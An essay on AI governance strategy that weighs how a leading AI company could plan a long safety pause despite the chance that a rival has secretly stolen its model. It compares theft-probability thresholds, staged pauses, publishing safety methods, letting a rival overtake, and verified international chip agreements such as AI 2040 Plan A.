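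A company can use the calculation to set its limit on the chance of theft. The long pause is better as long as that chance is below 3/(3 + *X*), where *X* is the harm of being overtaken. A company that puts the harm at 9 would set its limit at 25%, and one that puts it at 27 would set it at 10%. Publishing the limit would also reveal how bad the company thought being overtaken would be, and outsiders could argue with its judgment.

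Such a clause would give weak evidence a proportionate effect. In an earlier example, a doubtful tip from an informant raised the chance of theft from 18% to 46%, which would take the company past a 25% limit. A vague rumour that raised the chance only to 20% would not.

The number is hard to estimate because reasonable guesses about theft vary so widely that two honest people could easily put it on opposite sides of the limit. An executive who wanted to release the model could favour whichever estimate allowed it.

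An outside evaluator would have less reason to do this, but might not get the information in time. A four-month pause would need a much quicker process than the one described in *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a researcher at the evaluator METR. When METR gathered material for a report on the risk of losing control of AI, lawyers and communications staff went over the companies' answers, and the companies could redact whatever they wanted. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss everything. In one exercise, a single METR employee worked inside a company for three weeks without being able to discuss the work with a manager.

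Executives would gain little from overstating the chance of theft if passing the limit led to shorter stages, extra security work and a report to the government, instead of permission to release the model. But they might then understate it to avoid the extra duties. A better rule would have someone other than the executives make the estimate, and would fix in advance how much common kinds of evidence should change it.

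### Sharing the safety work

Starting early, pausing in stages and stating a probability are all meant to keep the leader from being overtaken during a long pause. The leader can also reduce the harm of being overtaken by publishing its safety methods, so that whoever passes it can use them. Suppose the chance of theft is 25% and the harm from being overtaken is 12. The long pause would then be a mistake, because 12 is above the break-even value of 9. If shared methods reduced the harm to 6, the long pause would be the better choice.

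A secret thief would be running the same model, so the leader's tests and fixes would probably work on the stolen copy too. But the leader would have to publish them during the pause, because a paper that came out after four months could reach the thief too late to affect its next model.

Competitors are more likely to adopt cheap safety methods than expensive ones. A leader that isn't sure of its lead therefore has a reason to put some of its effort into cheap methods, even if more expensive ones would make its own model safer. If it keeps its lead, it can still use the expensive methods.

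Sharing can also help a rival make its models more capable. Greenblatt and his co-author want AI systems to become better at research that is hard to check, because a safe handoff depends on it. They admit that this work is capabilities research and could speed up AI progress. A company that published everything it learned during its pause would lose some of its lead.

*AI 2040* goes much further and proposes making all AI research public. The METR researcher's essay explains that, roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, and anyone could run the same experiments. The weights would stay off limits, even to the researchers who work on the models. Outsiders could then look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. The researcher supports the idea but thinks it would largely wipe out the companies' valuable intellectual property and give up a "huge chunk" of the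 American lead over China. Publishing only safety methods would give up much less, and a company could do it without anyone's permission.

### Letting a rival overtake

In the roadmap's most drastic option, which Greenblatt and his co-author call "self immolation", the company puts everything into safety and lets a competitor overtake it. Sharing is essential to this option.

A hidden theft can't ruin this plan by removing the lead, because the company has already decided to give it up. The theft only means that the research has to be ready sooner. Giving up the lead could also make the company's warnings more convincing, because governments and competitors can more easily dismiss a company that is still selling the product it warns about.

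The company would also give up most of its control over what happened next. Once overtaken, it would be studying older models unless the new leader gave it access to its own, and it would probably have less money. Greenblatt and his co-author worry that the competitor would make poor use of the research, but they caution that a company that wants to stay ahead has an obvious interest in believing that nobody else would be as careful.

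That caution doesn't remove the problem, particularly if the company can't tell who will overtake it. It could agree to transfer staff and methods to a known competitor, much as OpenAI once promised to do. But it couldn't make such an agreement with a thief it didn't know about, so the thief would get only the methods the company had published.

### An agreement in place of a lead

A verified agreement would replace the lead, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed proposal for one. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China begin by publicly declaring their computing power, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. Training resumes under joint rules after long negotiations.

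The rules depend on controlling chips, which are harder to hide than software. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how the two governments take joint control of new chips. They find existing ones by checking customer records and looking for AI data centres, which are enormous. They move the chips to licensed sites where each side's auditors can see what the other's chips are doing. Companies keep developing AI below a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at models about as able as the best human experts, and use those models to work on alignment for several years.

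Under this agreement, neither government has to know exactly who is ahead. A country that had secretly stolen a model couldn't use it for forbidden research on monitored chips without the other side noticing, though it could still use the model on chips it had hidden.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5% of existing chips and thinks a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The project's *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently, it could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In the discussion below that post, a commenter put the median at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, without accounting for the chance of detection.

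That would be about 18 times the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. If each copy of a stolen model needed 16 H100s, as in the earlier example, the hidden chips could run more than 90,000 copies, so theft would still matter. The plan limits outgoing data so tightly that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices, but these measures do nothing about a model stolen before the deal. This is one reason to start early, when the best model available to steal is less capable. A member of the team says covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has started to speed up its own development.

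Better methods could eventually make even a small number of hidden chips dangerous. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked what would keep a deal stable if both governments learned of a method efficient enough to build superintelligence in secret. Each might break the deal for fear that the other already had. Astral Codex Ten accepts that an agreement based on tracking chips can't last once a dangerous model needs only the hardware of a university laboratory. The plan's safety work therefore has to be finished within a decade or two.

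The deal could also collapse before then. The forecaster Tom Davidson objects that the plan builds up "dry tinder", a huge stock of chips that countries could quickly use in an AI race if the rules broke down. According to 80,000 Hours, one of the plan's four principles is that chips built since the deal should be destroyed if it breaks down, for instance through switches that the rival controls. The team is also interested in a version that limits chips more and methods less, which would leave fewer chips to destroy.

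A proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would stop progress instead of pacing it. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, monitor those above 10^22, and ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that an American and Chinese pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They admit that their agreement would give up the American lead and that inspections could expose sensitive information.

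Neither agreement could begin immediately. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could check each other's data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One approach needs special hardware in the data centres and a shared facility, trusted by both sides, that can examine records without revealing their contents. Astral Codex Ten gives a more optimistic estimate, putting the necessary technology one to two years away. On either estimate, a company that has to start its pause next month can't rely on these checks.

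### Whether the agreement assumes too much

Dave Friedman thinks the larger obstacle is political. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, he argues that a scenario meant to test a policy can't "simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". He points out that the plan's own authors give it only a 3–15% chance of happening and, if it does happen, about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo put the chance of Plan A or something similar slightly higher, at 5–20%.

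Friedman accepts that both governments could fear uncontrolled AI, but he doubts that this would lead to a deal both would sign. To attract China, Plan A offers access to American methods and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but they can't give it a reason to keep doing so as power shifts. He also notes that the plan calls for covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, while its own assessment lists essential parts of the verification system as not started or behind schedule.

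The AI Futures Project has a partial answer. A critic on a discussion forum argued that China might not expect to fall behind and so might see no need for a deal. One of the project's writers replied that the country falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, and that if China caught up, the United States would be the one with more reason.

A hidden theft would undermine this answer. China would know it was nearly level and might want the deal less, while the United States would still think it was well ahead and would want the deal no more than before. American negotiators might also demand terms that suited a six-month lead they no longer had. Declarations and inspections could help correct the mistake, but only after the two sides had agreed to them.

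Friedman's objection is a strong reason not to build a company's safety plan around Plan A, but a weaker reason not to prepare for such a deal, since even a 10% chance of a decade for safety work could be worth more than any company's pause. He proposes starting instead with small, reversible steps, such as notifications, inspections of declared civilian data centres, shared tests for particular dangers, and crisis hotlines. A leader might also learn more about its rival's resources from these steps. They wouldn't reveal an intelligence agency running a stolen model at a secret site, so a leader with only these measures would still need its other precautions.

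### If nobody has stolen the model

Precautions against a hidden theft have drawbacks even if no theft has happened. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists measures meant to be cheap or clearly useful even if the feared risk turns out to be unlikely, without systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. The list concerns the automation of AI research, but the same criteria suit precautions against theft.

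| Design | What the leader gains without a theft | What it may lose unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Early safety work | Tests and tools that are ready when the dangerous model arrives | Research that a better model could have done faster |
| Pausing in stages | Regular chances to notice a rival's honest progress | Time for safety work, if a false alarm ends the pause |
| A stated probability | A rule that staff and outsiders can check | A useful delay, if the estimate is too high |
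| Sharing safety methods | Safer models at other companies | Part of its technical advantage |
| Being overtaken on purpose | More safety research and a credible warning | The whole lead |
| A verified agreement | Relief from the race with every country that joins | Much of the lead, and some secrecy |

Early safety work passes both tests most easily, because a company needs it in any case and can do a lot of it without stopping development. Sharing safety methods that take few resources to use passes them almost as easily, because a careless competitor is dangerous whether or not it has stolen anything.

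Letting a rival overtake does worst because, if no theft has happened, the company gives a real lead to someone who may be less careful. The second test is meant to avoid putting cautious companies at this disadvantage. Under the agreement, the leader gives up nearly as much of its lead, but it gets something substantial in return even without a theft, because its rivals have to slow down.

Stages and a stated probability are less useful the more often they raise false alarms. If a company ended its pause at every suspicious login, it would lose more safety work to false alarms than to actual theft.

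### Several ways to succeed

A leader doesn't have to choose only one of these designs. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens argues that most safety plans are chains of steps that each depend on a condition, so one false condition makes the whole plan fail. He lists eight conditions for Google's April 2025 plan, which he considers the best of any leading AI company's. They include that capabilities improve without large jumps, that tests can detect dangerous abilities, and that Google will use enough computing power for alignment even when other uses would be more profitable. If the eight conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 43%.

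Dickens wants plans with several routes, so that a second works if the first one's condition is false, and a third works if both fail. He considers Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) the best published example. It considers four possible futures and how each could end well. Barnett and Scher prefer the one in which countries first build the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, which could later support a global halt. Dickens thinks this one depends on the fewest conditions, but he adds that plans should be judged by how likely all their conditions are to hold, so a short list of unlikely ones is no improvement.

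The same hidden theft could defeat all the usual plans for using a lead, such as a long late pause, a promise to delay while ahead and a merger with a competitor, so having several of them gives less protection than it appears to. Suppose the chance of theft is 25%, and each of these three plans has a 50% chance of working if there was no theft and no chance if there was. If they otherwise succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 0.75 × (1 − 0.5³), or about 66%. Adding a fourth plan of the same kind raises this to 70%. Instead changing one of the original three so that it also works half the time after a theft raises it to 78%.

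Early safety work, shared methods and a verified agreement can each still help after a theft. Securing the weights before training the dangerous model can also help, if the leader has time. A company can begin most of this alone, but some of these measures conflict. Publishing methods may shorten the lead that a pause depends on, and a company that has let itself be overtaken can't return to a plan that requires a lead.

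Dickens wants AI companies to publish what they will do if a step of their main plan fails. For a company that intends to pause, one such step is keeping its lead until the pause ends. The company should plan for discovering, in the second month, that a rival has been running a stolen copy of its model since before the pause began. It should specify which safety results it will release that day, which work will continue, who will contact the rival's government, and whether it will start training again.
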